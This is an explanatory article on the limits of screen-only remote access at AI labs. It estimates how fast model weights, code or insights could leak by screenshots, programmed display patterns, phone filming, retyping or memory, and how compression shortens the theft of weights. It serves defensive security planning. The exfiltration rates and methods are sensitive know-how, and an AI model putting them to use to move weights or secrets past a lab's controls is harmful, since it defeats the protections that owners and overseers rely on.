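# What can leak through a screen: the limits of screen-only access at AI labs

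## What screen-only access is and what it blocks

Screen-only access lets someone work on a remote computer without storing its files on their own. The user sits at a laptop or terminal, called the endpoint, and sees the desktop of a second machine in a data centre. Keystrokes and mouse movements travel to that machine, and a picture of its screen travels back. Administrators block whatever else the connection could carry, including file transfer, the clipboard, printing and USB storage. This lets an AI lab keep its source code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) on servers it controls while researchers edit, run and debug code from their desks.

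Vendors sell the arrangement as virtual desktop infrastructure, or VDI. Its users outside AI include American defence contractors, who use it to handle sensitive government documents from ordinary laptops. ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a white paper on how VDI fits the US defence department's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, describes the endpoint as merely a conduit for encrypted keyboard, video and mouse traffic. But the protection ends once the video is displayed, because a legible picture of a document is a copy of the document. Anything a protected system shows on its screen can leave through this display channel.

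### One keystroke, there and back

*The Remote Framebuffer Protocol* (Richardson and Levine, 2011) describes how RFB, the protocol used in the remote-desktop system VNC, handles a keypress. When a researcher types the letter k in a code editor, the endpoint sends the server a short message reporting which key was pressed. The editor is running on the server, so it inserts the letter into a file on the server's disk and redraws its window in the framebuffer, the block of memory that holds the colour of every pixel on the remote screen. The endpoint has meanwhile asked for any changes to the screen, and the server replies with one or more rectangles of pixels, each with a header giving its position, size and encoding method. The endpoint draws the rectangles, and the researcher sees a k.

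Only a patch of pixels reaches the user's terminal. The file, the editor and the rest of the project stay on the server. Because the terminal holds so little, a user can disconnect, sit down at a different one and find the session exactly as it was.

Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol* (RDP) achieves the same result differently. A video driver on the server packs the display output into network packets, and the endpoint turns them back into drawing commands. RDP also saves bandwidth by caching pieces of the picture, some of them persistently. Unless an administrator turns persistent caching off, fragments of old screens can remain on the endpoint after a session, so it's worth checking the settings before relying on a claim that nothing is stored on the laptop.

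### Closing the other routes

Microsoft designed RDP to carry much more than a picture. The protocol supports up to 64,000 separate channels, and its standard features let a user copy and paste between the two machines, print from the remote session to a local printer, and open local drives inside the remote desktop. It can also redirect ports and sound. Microsoft publishes separate extensions for USB devices, graphics and input, so disabling the clipboard does not block USB devices. Even RFB, a much simpler protocol, has a separate message type for sending cut text from the server to the viewer.

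Internet access from inside the session is easier to overlook because it does not involve the endpoint. If the remote machine has a browser that can reach any website, a user can upload a file directly from the server, and no restriction on the laptop will prevent it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND on protecting AI know-how, lists the controls needed. At the third of its five security levels, the first with a formal programme against insider threats, a lab limits or blocks screen capture, printing and clipboard export. It bans USB drives, apart from monitored exceptions, and restricts browsers to an approved list of sites. It also bans personal devices, even where they could connect through remote desktop.

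The US Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) includes a test for whether a setup qualifies as screen-only. An endpoint falls outside a contractor's security assessment only if its configuration prevents it from processing, storing or transmitting protected information beyond keyboard, video and mouse traffic, and the contractor must be ready to justify that claim. A laptop that can paste protected text out of the session fails. The test works well for the routes around the display but doesn't address leaks through the display itself. The guide counts even accessing information as processing it, so the allowance for video looks like a practical decision about where an assessment should stop, and it isn't evidence that pictures are harmless.

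### Bits, bytes and the cost of one open route

A bit is the smallest unit of data, a single 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough to store one ordinary keyboard character. People usually give file sizes in bytes and transmission speeds in bits per second (the bit rate), so comparing the two means multiplying the size by eight first:

time to copy = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bit rate

At a hypothetical leak rate of 1,000 bits per second, a page of 3,000 characters (24,000 bits) would get out in 24 seconds. A terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 250 years. If someone forgot to disable file transfer and the connection ran at a billion bits per second, the terabyte would get out in a little over two hours.

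The fastest open route determines how long it takes to get data out. An estimate of what can leak through a screen therefore holds only for a session in which the other routes are closed, and an assessor should confirm that they are before calculating anything.

### Five ways to take data from a display

With those routes closed, five ways of capturing the picture remain.

1. Screenshot: software on the endpoint saves a still image of what the screen shows.
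2. Recording of the picture stream: software on the endpoint, or equipment attached to its video output, saves the moving picture continuously.
3. Photograph or video: a separate camera, usually a phone, captures the monitor from outside.
4. Hand copying: a person writes down or retypes what the screen shows.
5. Memory: a person reads the screen, walks away and reproduces the content later.

A lab can try to block or log screenshots and most recordings, because they happen on a machine it can manage. Taking a photo with a phone, writing notes by hand or memorizing what is on the screen leaves nothing in the computer's logs, and the lab can limit these only by controlling the room.

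Someone other than the user can also photograph or memorize what is on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shoulder surfing, or directly observing someone else's screen or workspace, among the ways to steal AI know-how. They cite experiments from 2016 across 46 companies in eight countries. In 91 percent of attempts, hired testers captured sensitive information by looking, and about half of all attempts took under 15 minutes. The experiments took place in general corporate workplaces, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence about a lab with guarded rooms. It is more relevant to a researcher working in a shared office or at a conference.

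How much data any of these methods yields depends on what the screen shows. In ordinary display, it shows what a person would normally read, such as code, charts or documents. In programmed display, software on the remote machine draws data as dense patterns for another machine to read. Programmed display can carry much more data because text uses the screen inefficiently. In one common pixel format that Richardson and Levine describe, each pixel uses 24 bits, so a letter in a box of 10 by 20 pixels takes up 4,800 bits of uncompressed picture to convey one byte. Dense patterns waste far less, but compression and camera quality keep the real rate well below the theoretical one.

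Programmed display requires the ability to run code on the remote machine. AI researchers nearly always have this ability because they run code for their work, while a clerk whose session offers only a document viewer does not. Screen-only access is therefore a weaker barrier at an AI lab than in many of the offices that already use it.

### An honest user or a dishonest one

An intruder who controls an honest researcher's laptop can leak the same image as a dishonest researcher using an uncompromised laptop.

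An intruder on the endpoint can take screenshots and record the stream without the user noticing. The intruder may also be able to act inside the session, because the server receives input as key and pointer events, which don't show whether a person or a program produced them. Screen-only access still helps, because the laptop holds no project files to copy and the intruder gets only what crosses the screen. ND-ISAC likewise says that VDI reduces the consequences of a compromised endpoint, but that the endpoint still needs its own security controls.

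A dishonest researcher can use all five capture methods, including the three that no software on the endpoint can detect. They also know which pages are worth photographing, which can matter more than speed. But an employee has a reputation, a job and a legal position to lose, so the risk of being identified may deter an insider even though it wouldn't deter a foreign hacking group. A mark in the picture that identifies the session points to the culprit if an insider took the picture, but to the victim of the intrusion if an outsider did.

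RAND's earlier report on protecting model weights (2024) puts insiders and capable outside criminals in the same class of attacker because robust defence against either costs about the same. It adds that the specific measures overlap only partly. For example, a lab that has hardened its laptops against malware may have done very little to stop insiders from photographing screens with their phones.

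### What there is to take, and why it sits on servers

The assets that matter at an AI lab include model weights, code and hyperparameters. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model performs well. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Code is the programs that prepare data and train and run models, such as a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose for a training run, including the batch size, the mixture of data and the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. For example, a line in a configuration file might set the learning rate to 0.0003.

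The last kind is the algorithmic insight, a technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. One example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is the finding, published in 2022, that for a fixed amount of computing, training often goes better with more data and a smaller model than had been usual. Before publication, this was a valuable secret that could be stated in one sentence. The researchers warn that seeing a screen can be enough to learn some insights.

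The categories overlap. The same training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. The relevant size for an assessor is that of the smallest version a thief could use, which may be a paragraph even when the code fills a repository. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

The strongest published reason for keeping sensitive material off laptops concerns model weights. RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. At the second level, weights are stored only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops, and nobody may copy them to arbitrary files or systems. RAND argues that a lab has to gather its copies into a few monitored places before most other controls can work. The second level does not require screen-only access, but staff do need some way to work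 with weights without having a copy, and a remote desktop is an obvious candidate.

The second level does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system protected only to that standard. The third level addresses them by removing even authorised users' direct read access to the weights and requiring them to use restricted interfaces. As an alternative, it permits an isolated network on which engineers can use the weights freely, provided that no electronic device enters or leaves the room. RAND acknowledges that this relies on people being able to take out little information through memory, paper and other nondigital means, and expects that it may become harder to ensure that nobody brings in digital technology.

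Screen-only access depends on a similar assumption with less to support it, because people working from home aren't searched as they can be at the door of a secure room. RAND also limited its report to weights partly because they are easier to protect. It notes that a model's architecture is so much smaller that an engineer can leave with it memorized. The same screen therefore protects some assets better than others, so an assessor has to ask separately about each one how large its smallest useful form is, how fast it could leave by the quickest route still open, and who would notice while it was leaving.

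## Calculating how fast data can leave through a display

Four numbers determine the maximum rate at which a display can leak data: its width and height in pixels, the number of bits that describe each pixel's colour, and the number of pictures, or frames, it shows each second.

display rate = width × height × bits per pixel × frames per second

A standard 1080p monitor is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. At 24 bits a pixel, one frame holds about 50 million bits, or 6.2 megabytes. At 60 frames a second, the monitor can show at most about 3 billion bits a second (3 Gbit/s). A 4K monitor, at 3,840 by 2,160, has four times as many pixels and can show at most about 11.9 Gbit/s. Doubling the refresh rate to 120 frames a second doubles either maximum, and a second monitor adds its own maximum to the total.

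To reach this ceiling, someone would have to fill every pixel of every frame with an unpredictable colour and read each one back without a mistake. A recorder plugged into the video output of the machine that holds the data could come close. With screen-only access, the picture has to cross a network before anyone can capture it, which cuts the rate by a factor of hundreds.

### What a remote session carries

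Few networks could carry 3 Gbit/s to every researcher's desk, so remote-desktop software compresses the picture. According to Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements*, RDP uses caching, sends only the parts of the screen that have changed, and picks different compression methods for different kinds of content. When nothing on the screen changes, it sends only about 0.3 kilobits a second (kbit/s).

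Microsoft estimates that someone working in Word on a single 1080p monitor uses 100 to 150 kbit/s. It puts full-screen video at 7.5 to 8.5 million bits a second (Mbit/s), or 2.5 to 3.1 Mbit/s if the session uses the H.264 video format. Other vendors' figures differ by several times for what sounds like the same work. Citrix's *Design Decision* reports tests with 2021 software that averaged 22 kbit/s for office applications and about 1.7 Mbit/s for a 1080p YouTube video. Teradici's *Capacity Planning Tips*, written for the rival PCoIP protocol, recommends allowing 150 to 250 kbit/s for office work and 10 to 13 Mbit/s for a 1080p video window. HP's *Network Capacity Planning Guidelines* gives figures as low as 80 kbit/s for office work once an administrator has tuned the settings. The gap is probably partly because Citrix measured averages, while the PCoIP figures are for planning how much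 network capacity to set aside.

Microsoft's guide lists the data rate of uncompressed 1080p video at 30 frames a second as about 237 Mbps, which would normally mean megabits per second. The arithmetic works only in megabytes, so the true rate is about 2 Gbit/s. Units in documents like these are worth checking, because an engineer who copied the number would underestimate the rate by a factor of eight.

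Compression sets a second, lower limit on how fast data can leak. The endpoint builds its picture from the compressed stream, so capturing that picture can't recover more new data than the stream delivered. A session that carries 8 Mbit/s can't leak more than 8 Mbit/s through its display, however many pixels the monitor has. The same limit applies to software that records the session, a recorder on the laptop's video output and a phone pointed at the monitor.

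But the figure for Word describes how much bandwidth a researcher who mostly edits text normally needs, not the most their session could carry. Programmed display would change much of the screen in every frame, as video does, and Microsoft designed RDP to use whatever bandwidth is free. Microsoft's *Assess network capacity and speed requirements for Azure Virtual Desktop* recommends 1.5 Mbit/s for light users and up to 15 Mbit/s for power users, so even a light user's session has roughly ten times the bandwidth that typing in Word requires. A reasonable working figure is 10 Mbit/s. A lab that knows its own network should replace it with the highest rate a single session can reach, which could be well above 10 Mbit/s on a fast office network, or below it if an administrator has capped the session.

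The useful data rate will usually be lower than the rate of the video stream. Most video compression is lossy, so it discards detail a viewer is unlikely to miss, such as slight differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. A page of text remains readable after compression, but a dense pattern in which every pixel matters does not. RDP also reduces image quality and frame rate when other applications need the network, so some frames never arrive. Programmed display therefore has to use much of the picture for redundant data.

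Suppose, hypothetically, that only one bit survives in each 4-by-4 block of pixels and that 10 distinct frames arrive each second. A 1080p screen can then transmit 1,920 × 1,080 ÷ 16 × 10 bits per second, or about 1.3 Mbit/s. That is less than 1/2,000 of the raw ceiling, and error correction would reduce it further.

Security testers have publicly demonstrated programmed display on locked-down remote desktops since 2017, as Help Net Security reported.

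### Filming patterns with a camera

A camera adds further losses. A rectangular screen becomes a trapezoid when the camera views it from an angle, and a shaky hand or poor focus blends neighbouring pixels together. *RescQR* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes how a single camera frame often contains strips of two or more screen frames, with blurred bands where the pixels were still changing colour. This happens because the monitor redraws its picture line by line and the phone's sensor also reads the scene line by line. Many phones record only 30 or 60 frames a second, so running the display faster than that produces more of these mixed frames.

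Engineers have measured how much data a screen can send to a camera because they want to use screens to transfer files to phones, or to add information to advertisements and slides. A few of their headline rates include bits that the camera read incorrectly. The relevant measure for a leak is goodput, which *DeepLight* (2021) defines as the number of useful bits correctly received, excluding error-correction overhead.

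Goodput can be much lower than the raw rate. In *AirCode*, Qian, Lu and colleagues (2021) hid data in ordinary-looking videos on a 1080p monitor running at 120 frames a second and filmed it with a Nexus 6P phone. They received 1,069 kbit/s with about 5 percent of the bits wrong, but the goodput was about 140 to 180 kbit/s. Shrinking the cells that carried the data raised the raw rate from 163 to 2,855 kbit/s, but goodput stopped improving after it reached 182 kbit/s because the phone misread too many of the smallest cells. Goodput also dropped sharply once the phone was more than 90 centimetres from the monitor.

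Small mistakes in locating the screen matter too. Qian and colleagues tested an earlier system, ChromaCode, which had reached 551 kbit/s with 8 percent of its bits wrong. When the software placed the screen's outline within 4 pixels of its true position in a 720p video, about 2 percent of the bits were wrong. Beyond that the error rate rose steeply, and at 15 pixels the link failed.

The display-rate formula still works for a camera if its inputs describe what the camera can reliably read. Su, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Motion-Aware Optical Camera Communication with Event Cameras*, placed an event camera 1.25 metres from a 60-hertz monitor. In an event camera, each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen, so the device doesn't take whole pictures at fixed intervals. Their best pattern was a grid of 80 by 80 black or white cells, each worth one bit. Every second frame was blank,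 which left 30 data frames a second, and error correction took up 96 of every 255 symbols. The expected rate is therefore:

80 × 80 cells × 1 bit × 30 frames × 159/255 ≈ 120 kbit/s

They measured 114 kbit/s. When they moved the camera by hand, they used a grid of only 16 by 16 cells, which cut the capacity to 7.68 kbit/s. About 1 percent of the bits in those tests were wrong before error correction.

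*Pixnet* (Perli, 2010) is both the oldest and the fastest of these academic results. It covered a 30-inch monitor of 2,560 by 1,600 pixels with a visible pattern and recovered about 15 Mbit/s from 2 metres away, counting only correctly decoded bits. The rate was up to 12 Mbit/s at 10 metres, and about 8 Mbit/s at 2 metres with the camera 60 degrees off to one side. A Nokia phone of the time gave 4.3 Mbit/s at 2 metres.

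Perli calculated the rates by multiplying the average amount of data each frame yielded by 30 frames a second, rather than by timing the transfer of a large file. One of the two main cameras, a 24-megapixel Nikon, couldn't shoot continuously at that speed. Even if the full 15 Mbit/s is accepted, it is about an eighth of a bit per pixel in each frame, compared with 24 bits in the raw formula.

Many later researchers gave up speed for other goals, such as hiding the data from people watching the screen. *DeepLight* achieved a goodput of about 0.95 kbit/s with a handheld phone at about 2 metres. *Multiuser Two-Dimensional Display Field Communication Using Orthogonal Frequency Subband Partitioning* (Singh and Jung, 2026) simulated sending separate hidden data to several viewers at once, and reached a total of 3 kbit/s for one viewer and 12 kbit/s for four.

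Others kept the pattern visible and tried to make ordinary phones more reliable. Han and colleagues, using standard QR codes, reached a goodput of 402 kbit/s from a raw rate of 804 kbit/s. Tom's Hardware's *Streaming QR codes at 60 FPS achieves nearly 190 KB/s data rate* covers a hobby project that sends files from one phone's screen to another phone's camera. Its developer reported about 1 Mbit/s handheld and 1.5 Mbit/s with both phones still. These figures aren't peer-reviewed, but they fall between Han and colleagues' result and Perli's figure for the Nokia. The developer built the project with an AI coding assistant, which suggests that a leaker wouldn't need a specialist's skills to reach these speeds.

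A defender can reasonably assume 1 Mbit/s for a phone filming a programmed display, and 10 Mbit/s as a cautious figure for a good camera on a stand. Changing the lighting in the room does little to reduce the rate, while distance and camera movement reduce it far more. Perli found no effect from daylight, fluorescent light or darkness. Su and colleagues saw no significant difference between night-time lighting and a sunlit room, and Qian and colleagues saw only a slight one.

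The monitors in these experiments showed the pattern directly from a local computer. In a remote session, compression would damage the pattern before a camera could film it, so the camera's data rate should be lower. The camera also can't extract data faster than the session carries it, so a camera capable of 10 Mbit/s would get at most 3 Mbit/s from a 3 Mbit/s session.

### Photographing ordinary text

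Someone who photographs ordinary text doesn't need to run anything on the remote machine, but the rate is much lower. A useful reference case is a screen showing 50 lines of 80 characters, with a person taking one photograph every 5 seconds and moving to the next page in between. At 6 bits a character, the rate is:

50 × 80 × 6 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 600 bytes a second

Each photograph captures 4,000 characters, or 3,000 bytes. At 720 photographs an hour, the bit rate is 4,800 bits a second, which adds up to about 2.2 megabytes of text an hour.

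Six bits a character is a compromise between two ways of measuring text. A plain text file uses eight bits a character, which would make the rate 800 bytes a second. But much of any text is predictable from what comes before, and a reader who has seen "the start of this paragra" can supply the rest. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use an old estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English contains only about 1 bit of information per character. At that rate, the same photographs would deliver 100 bytes a second. For comparisons with the size of a file on disk, 600 is much more accurate than 100.

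Most of the other assumptions make the estimate too high. Code has many short and blank lines, so few real screens contain 4,000 characters. Some photographs will be blurred, and someone has to turn the rest back into text without errors. A person taking 720 photographs an hour would also be easy to notice in an open office, though they may be alone at home.

On the other hand, a large monitor with small type can show several times as much text, and a leaker could film continuously while scrolling. At one full page a second, a video would capture 3,000 bytes a second, five times the reference case. Software that records the session on the endpoint could do the same with sharper pictures and without a phone. In both cases the limit is how quickly new pages appear. An intruder who secretly records an honest researcher gets only the pages the researcher opens, usually at far less than a page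 a second, because the researcher is reading and editing them.

### Copying by hand and from memory

An advanced typist manages about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second if a word averages five characters. At 6 bits a character, that's 60 bits or 7.5 bytes a second, one eightieth of the reference case. Handwriting at a plausible 20 words a minute comes to about 10 bits a second. Brackets, indentation and unfamiliar variable names would probably make both rates lower for code.

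Zheng and Meister put the same typist's rate at 10 bits a second, because they use Shannon's figure of 1 bit a character. They argue that this is roughly the rate of human behaviour in general, from typing to playing Tetris. The rate measures how much uncertainty a person's actions resolve each second, given everything they might have done instead. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses the example of a keyboard, where pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not count.

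The rate to use depends on the material. If a document's size on disk is known, roughly 60 bits a second is the right rate for estimating how long it would take to retype. A typist can't guess what comes next in data with no pattern, such as an encryption key. Zheng and Meister note that typing speed drops steeply for random characters, so 10 bits a second is the safer assumption for such data.

The best evidence on memory comes from competitions. In one event, contestants study pages of random binary digits for 5 minutes and then have 15 minutes to reproduce them. The record that Zheng and Meister cite is 1,467 correct digits, or 4.9 bits for each second of study. In another, contestants memorise a shuffled deck of cards but can't begin recalling it until 5 minutes after they first see it. The 2018 record holder needed 12.74 seconds to memorise the deck. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders,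 so this was 226 bits at nearly 18 bits a second. These feats are impressive, but a thief could take little data this way. The 1,467 digits amount to 183 bytes, about three lines of the reference page.

Some measurements in Zheng and Meister's survey are well above 10 bits a second, at 28 to 45 for reading English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. But a reading rate measures how fast someone can take in text, and most readers couldn't reproduce a page word for word afterwards.

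Photographic memory would be an exception, but Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for it weak, partly because people who had it ought to win every memory contest. They cite one 1970 report of a person who seemed to retain a random pattern of 10,000 dots after viewing it for 2 minutes, which would imply a rate of about 100 bits a second. No supporting reports have followed, and even that rate would be only about a fiftieth of the rate of photographing a screen.

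The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. That is a serious objection to treating 10 bits a second as the speed of the whole brain, but it matters much less for leaks, because reproducing a configuration file from memory is a conscious task.

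A person who memorised ten bits a second for an eight-hour day would retain 36 kilobytes. Nobody has shown that a person can memorise at contest speed for hours, so this is an upper limit on verbatim recall, and the real limit is probably much lower. An algorithmic insight that fits in a 200-character sentence is only about 200 bits, by Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per character, and would take about 20 seconds to memorise at the same rate.

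### Rates by route

The fastest and slowest rates below differ by a factor of about a billion. All the rates apply only while someone is capturing data, so breaks and missed pages would reduce the daily total. The first two rows are theoretical maximums that a compressed remote session will not approach.

| Route | Approximate rate | Order of magnitude (bits a second) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
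| Raw picture, 4K monitor | 11.9 Gbit/s | 10¹⁰ | 60 frames a second, with every pixel read correctly before any compression |
| Raw picture, 1080p monitor | 3 Gbit/s | 10⁹ | As above |
| Programmed display, recorded on the endpoint | 10 Mbit/s | 10⁷ | The session gets as much bandwidth as full-screen video, and nearly all of it carries recoverable data |
| Programmed display, filmed with a good camera | 10 Mbit/s | 10⁷ | A fixed camera, a large monitor and little damage from compression |
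| Programmed display, filmed with a phone | 1 Mbit/s | 10⁶ | A visible pattern, a steady phone and little damage from compression |
| Data hidden in ordinary-looking video, filmed with a phone | 1 to 180 kbit/s | 10³ to 10⁵ | Higher rates need a phone within about a metre |
| Ordinary display, recorded or filmed continuously | 24 kbit/s (3,000 bytes a second) | 10⁴ | A new page of 4,000 characters appears every second |
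| Ordinary display, photographed (reference case) | 4.8 kbit/s (600 bytes a second) | 10³ to 10⁴ | One legible photograph of a 4,000-character page every 5 seconds |
| Retyping | 60 bits a second | 10 to 10² | An expert typist at 120 words a minute, copying predictable text |
| Handwriting | 10 bits a second | 10 | An assumed 20 words a minute |
| Memory | 5 to 18 bits a second | 10 | A champion's pace, for minutes at most, with a total of a few hundred bytes |

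## Estimating how long it would take to copy model weights

The time needed to copy a model's weights depends first on the size of the file, which is simple to calculate:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the individual weights, and the bits per parameter reflect how precisely the lab stores each one. A model stored at 16 bits per parameter produces a file four times as large as the same model stored at 4 bits.

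Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because anyone can download it and check its size. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 5.6 TB.

The developer hudabey notes in *Kimi K3 GGUF* that Moonshot trained 2.72 trillion of K3's parameters to work in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and that no more precise version has come out. MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, so each weight takes an average of 4.25 bits, the figure used in *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026). The remaining 2 to 3 percent of K3's parameters take 16 bits each, which raises the overall average to about 4.5 bits.

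K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion. A thief would still need all 2.8 trillion, because different text activates different parts of the model. An assessor who mistakenly used the active count would underestimate the file size by a factor of 27.

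K3's size is still a good reference point at the end of 2026. Moonshot made its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by training K3 further, so it has the same 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report from October, described K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. Alibaba's largest, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA.

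### Estimating the size of closed models

An assessor inside a lab can look up the size of its weight files. Outsiders have to estimate it, because most closed labs don't publish parameter counts.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can work out many answers by reasoning, but it can't deduce the year a minor museum opened. It has to store that fact in its parameters, so a model that can recall more facts of this kind probably has more parameters.

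Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and fitted a line relating the scores of 93 open models to their known sizes. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. From closed models' scores, Li used the line to estimate 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90 percent interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The estimates don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

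One extra percentage point in a model's score raises its estimated size by about 16 percent, and only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. Refusals also lower the estimates, so the figures for cautious models are lower bounds. The method put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

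An early version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero at each level of difficulty, although the paper said it did not. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they warn readers not to trust that figure either.

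Li accepted much of the criticism, listed estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters under different scoring choices, and conceded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version of the paper no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions, but the 4.7 trillion figure is still only a rough guide.

If GPT-5.5 used 4.5 bits per parameter, as K3 does, Li's interval would correspond to a file of 0.8 to 8.5 TB, a range that includes K3's 1.56 TB. OpenAI may well use a different precision, so even that range could be too narrow.

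### Copying 1.56 terabytes

K3's weights amount to about 12.5 trillion bits. The times below are that number divided by the rate of each capture route, assuming someone captures data around the clock without having to repeat anything.

| Route | Rate | Time to copy 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 bits a second | 40,000 years |
| Retyping | 60 bits a second | 6,600 years |
| Ordinary display, photographed (reference case) | 600 bytes a second | 82 years |
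| Ordinary display, filmed continuously | 3,000 bytes a second | 16 years |
| Programmed display, filmed with a phone | 1 Mbit/s | 144 days |
| Programmed display, recorded or filmed with a good camera | 10 Mbit/s | 14 days |
| Programmed display, recorded in a faster session | 20 Mbit/s | 7.2 days |
| Raw picture, 1080p monitor | 3 Gbit/s | 70 minutes |
| Raw picture, 4K monitor | 11.9 Gbit/s | 17 minutes |

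Photographing the weights would take far too long. It would require 520 million photographs, and someone working eight hours a day would need about 250 years. The reference case of 82 years of nonstop work assumes 6 bits per character, but engineers usually view raw data in hexadecimal, which carries only 4 bits per character and would raise the figure to 124 years. A hundred people photographing different screens day and night would still need ten months. Even at the bottom of Li's interval for GPT-5.5, one person would need about 45 years.

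Programmed display reduces the copying time to months or days. The 20 Mbit/s row is a deliberately pessimistic case. It is twice the working figure for a single session and faster than any camera link researchers have measured, but an uncapped session on a fast office network might reach it, as might two 10 Mbit/s sessions controlled by one person. At that speed, copying a model in Li's size range for GPT-5.5 would take between 4 and 39 days.

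The 17-minute estimate in the last row doesn't apply to a compressed remote session, but it is a good reason to control who can attach a recorder to the machine that holds the weights.

The faster routes work only if a program in the researcher's session can read the weights in order to display them. It can't if researchers can only send questions to a model or start training jobs that run under a separate account. RAND's third security level removes even authorised users' direct read access, so it would block these routes as well as ordinary copying, provided that the restricted interface doesn't return the weights in some other form.

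Many researchers need to read weights, for example to study how a model works internally. For them, a lab can cap the session's data rate. At 1.5 Mbit/s, Microsoft's recommendation for light users, copying K3 would take at least 96 days. At 150 kbit/s, the top of Microsoft's estimate for typing in Word, it would take 2.6 years, but scrolling and video would become unpleasant. A cap on each session offers less protection if an intruder controls ten sessions. An egress limit can cover all the sessions together by capping how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic already uses one to protect its weights.

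If the session can read the weights and nobody has capped its data rate, the lab has to notice the copying before it finishes, which would take about a week at 20 Mbit/s.

### How much compression helps a thief

A thief could compress a model's weights before copying them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how small a stolen model could be made if the thief were willing to spend time and computing power restoring it afterwards. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, and it remained useful. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

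The damage was larger when measured by how well the restored model predicted ordinary text. Its average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it was about 1.5 times as uncertain about each next word or piece of a word, a kind of damage that a multiple-choice exam can miss.

Brown and colleagues describe the result as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a factor of about 14. K3 would shrink less because Moonshot already stores its weights at about 4.5 bits. Reaching 1.15 bits would make the file only about 4 times smaller, or 0.4 TB. Photographing that would still take 21 years. Copying it by programmed display would take 37 days at 1 Mbit/s, or just under two days at 20 Mbit/s.

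It isn't clear that a model as large as K3 would still work after compression to 1.15 bits. The same researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits, a bigger loss despite less compression. They did much less restoration work on that model, though, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

People who compress K3 to run it on their own hardware provide more direct evidence. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, reports that an 861 GB version picks the same most likely next word as the original about 90 percent of the time. The smallest version, at 594 GB, is 2.6 times smaller than the original and picks the same word 79 percent of the time. Unsloth labels it "1-bit", but its size works out at about 1.7 bits per parameter.

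Agreement of 79 percent doesn't mean the model is 79 percent as good, because two different words can be equally acceptable. Unsloth calls the smallest version surprisingly usable. It also reports that somebody else's slightly larger 619 GB version was about 21 times worse than its own on a standard measure of text prediction. File size alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a stolen copy would work.

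Unsloth has since reported that a 1-bit version of another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, completes 54 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, so a heavily compressed model can evidently still do valuable work. Unsloth's compressed versions also have to run as they are, whereas a thief could repair the model after copying it, so the smallest useful size for K3 is probably below 594 GB. A reasonable planning range is 0.4 to 0.6 TB, which would take roughly two to three days to copy at 20 Mbit/s.

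Compressing the weights also leaves a trace, because the thief has to do it on the lab's machines before sending anything out. But the job may be too small to stand out. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* describes a public compressed version of K3 that took only 35 to 40 minutes to produce on one server with eight GPUs, though it reports no benchmark results for that version.

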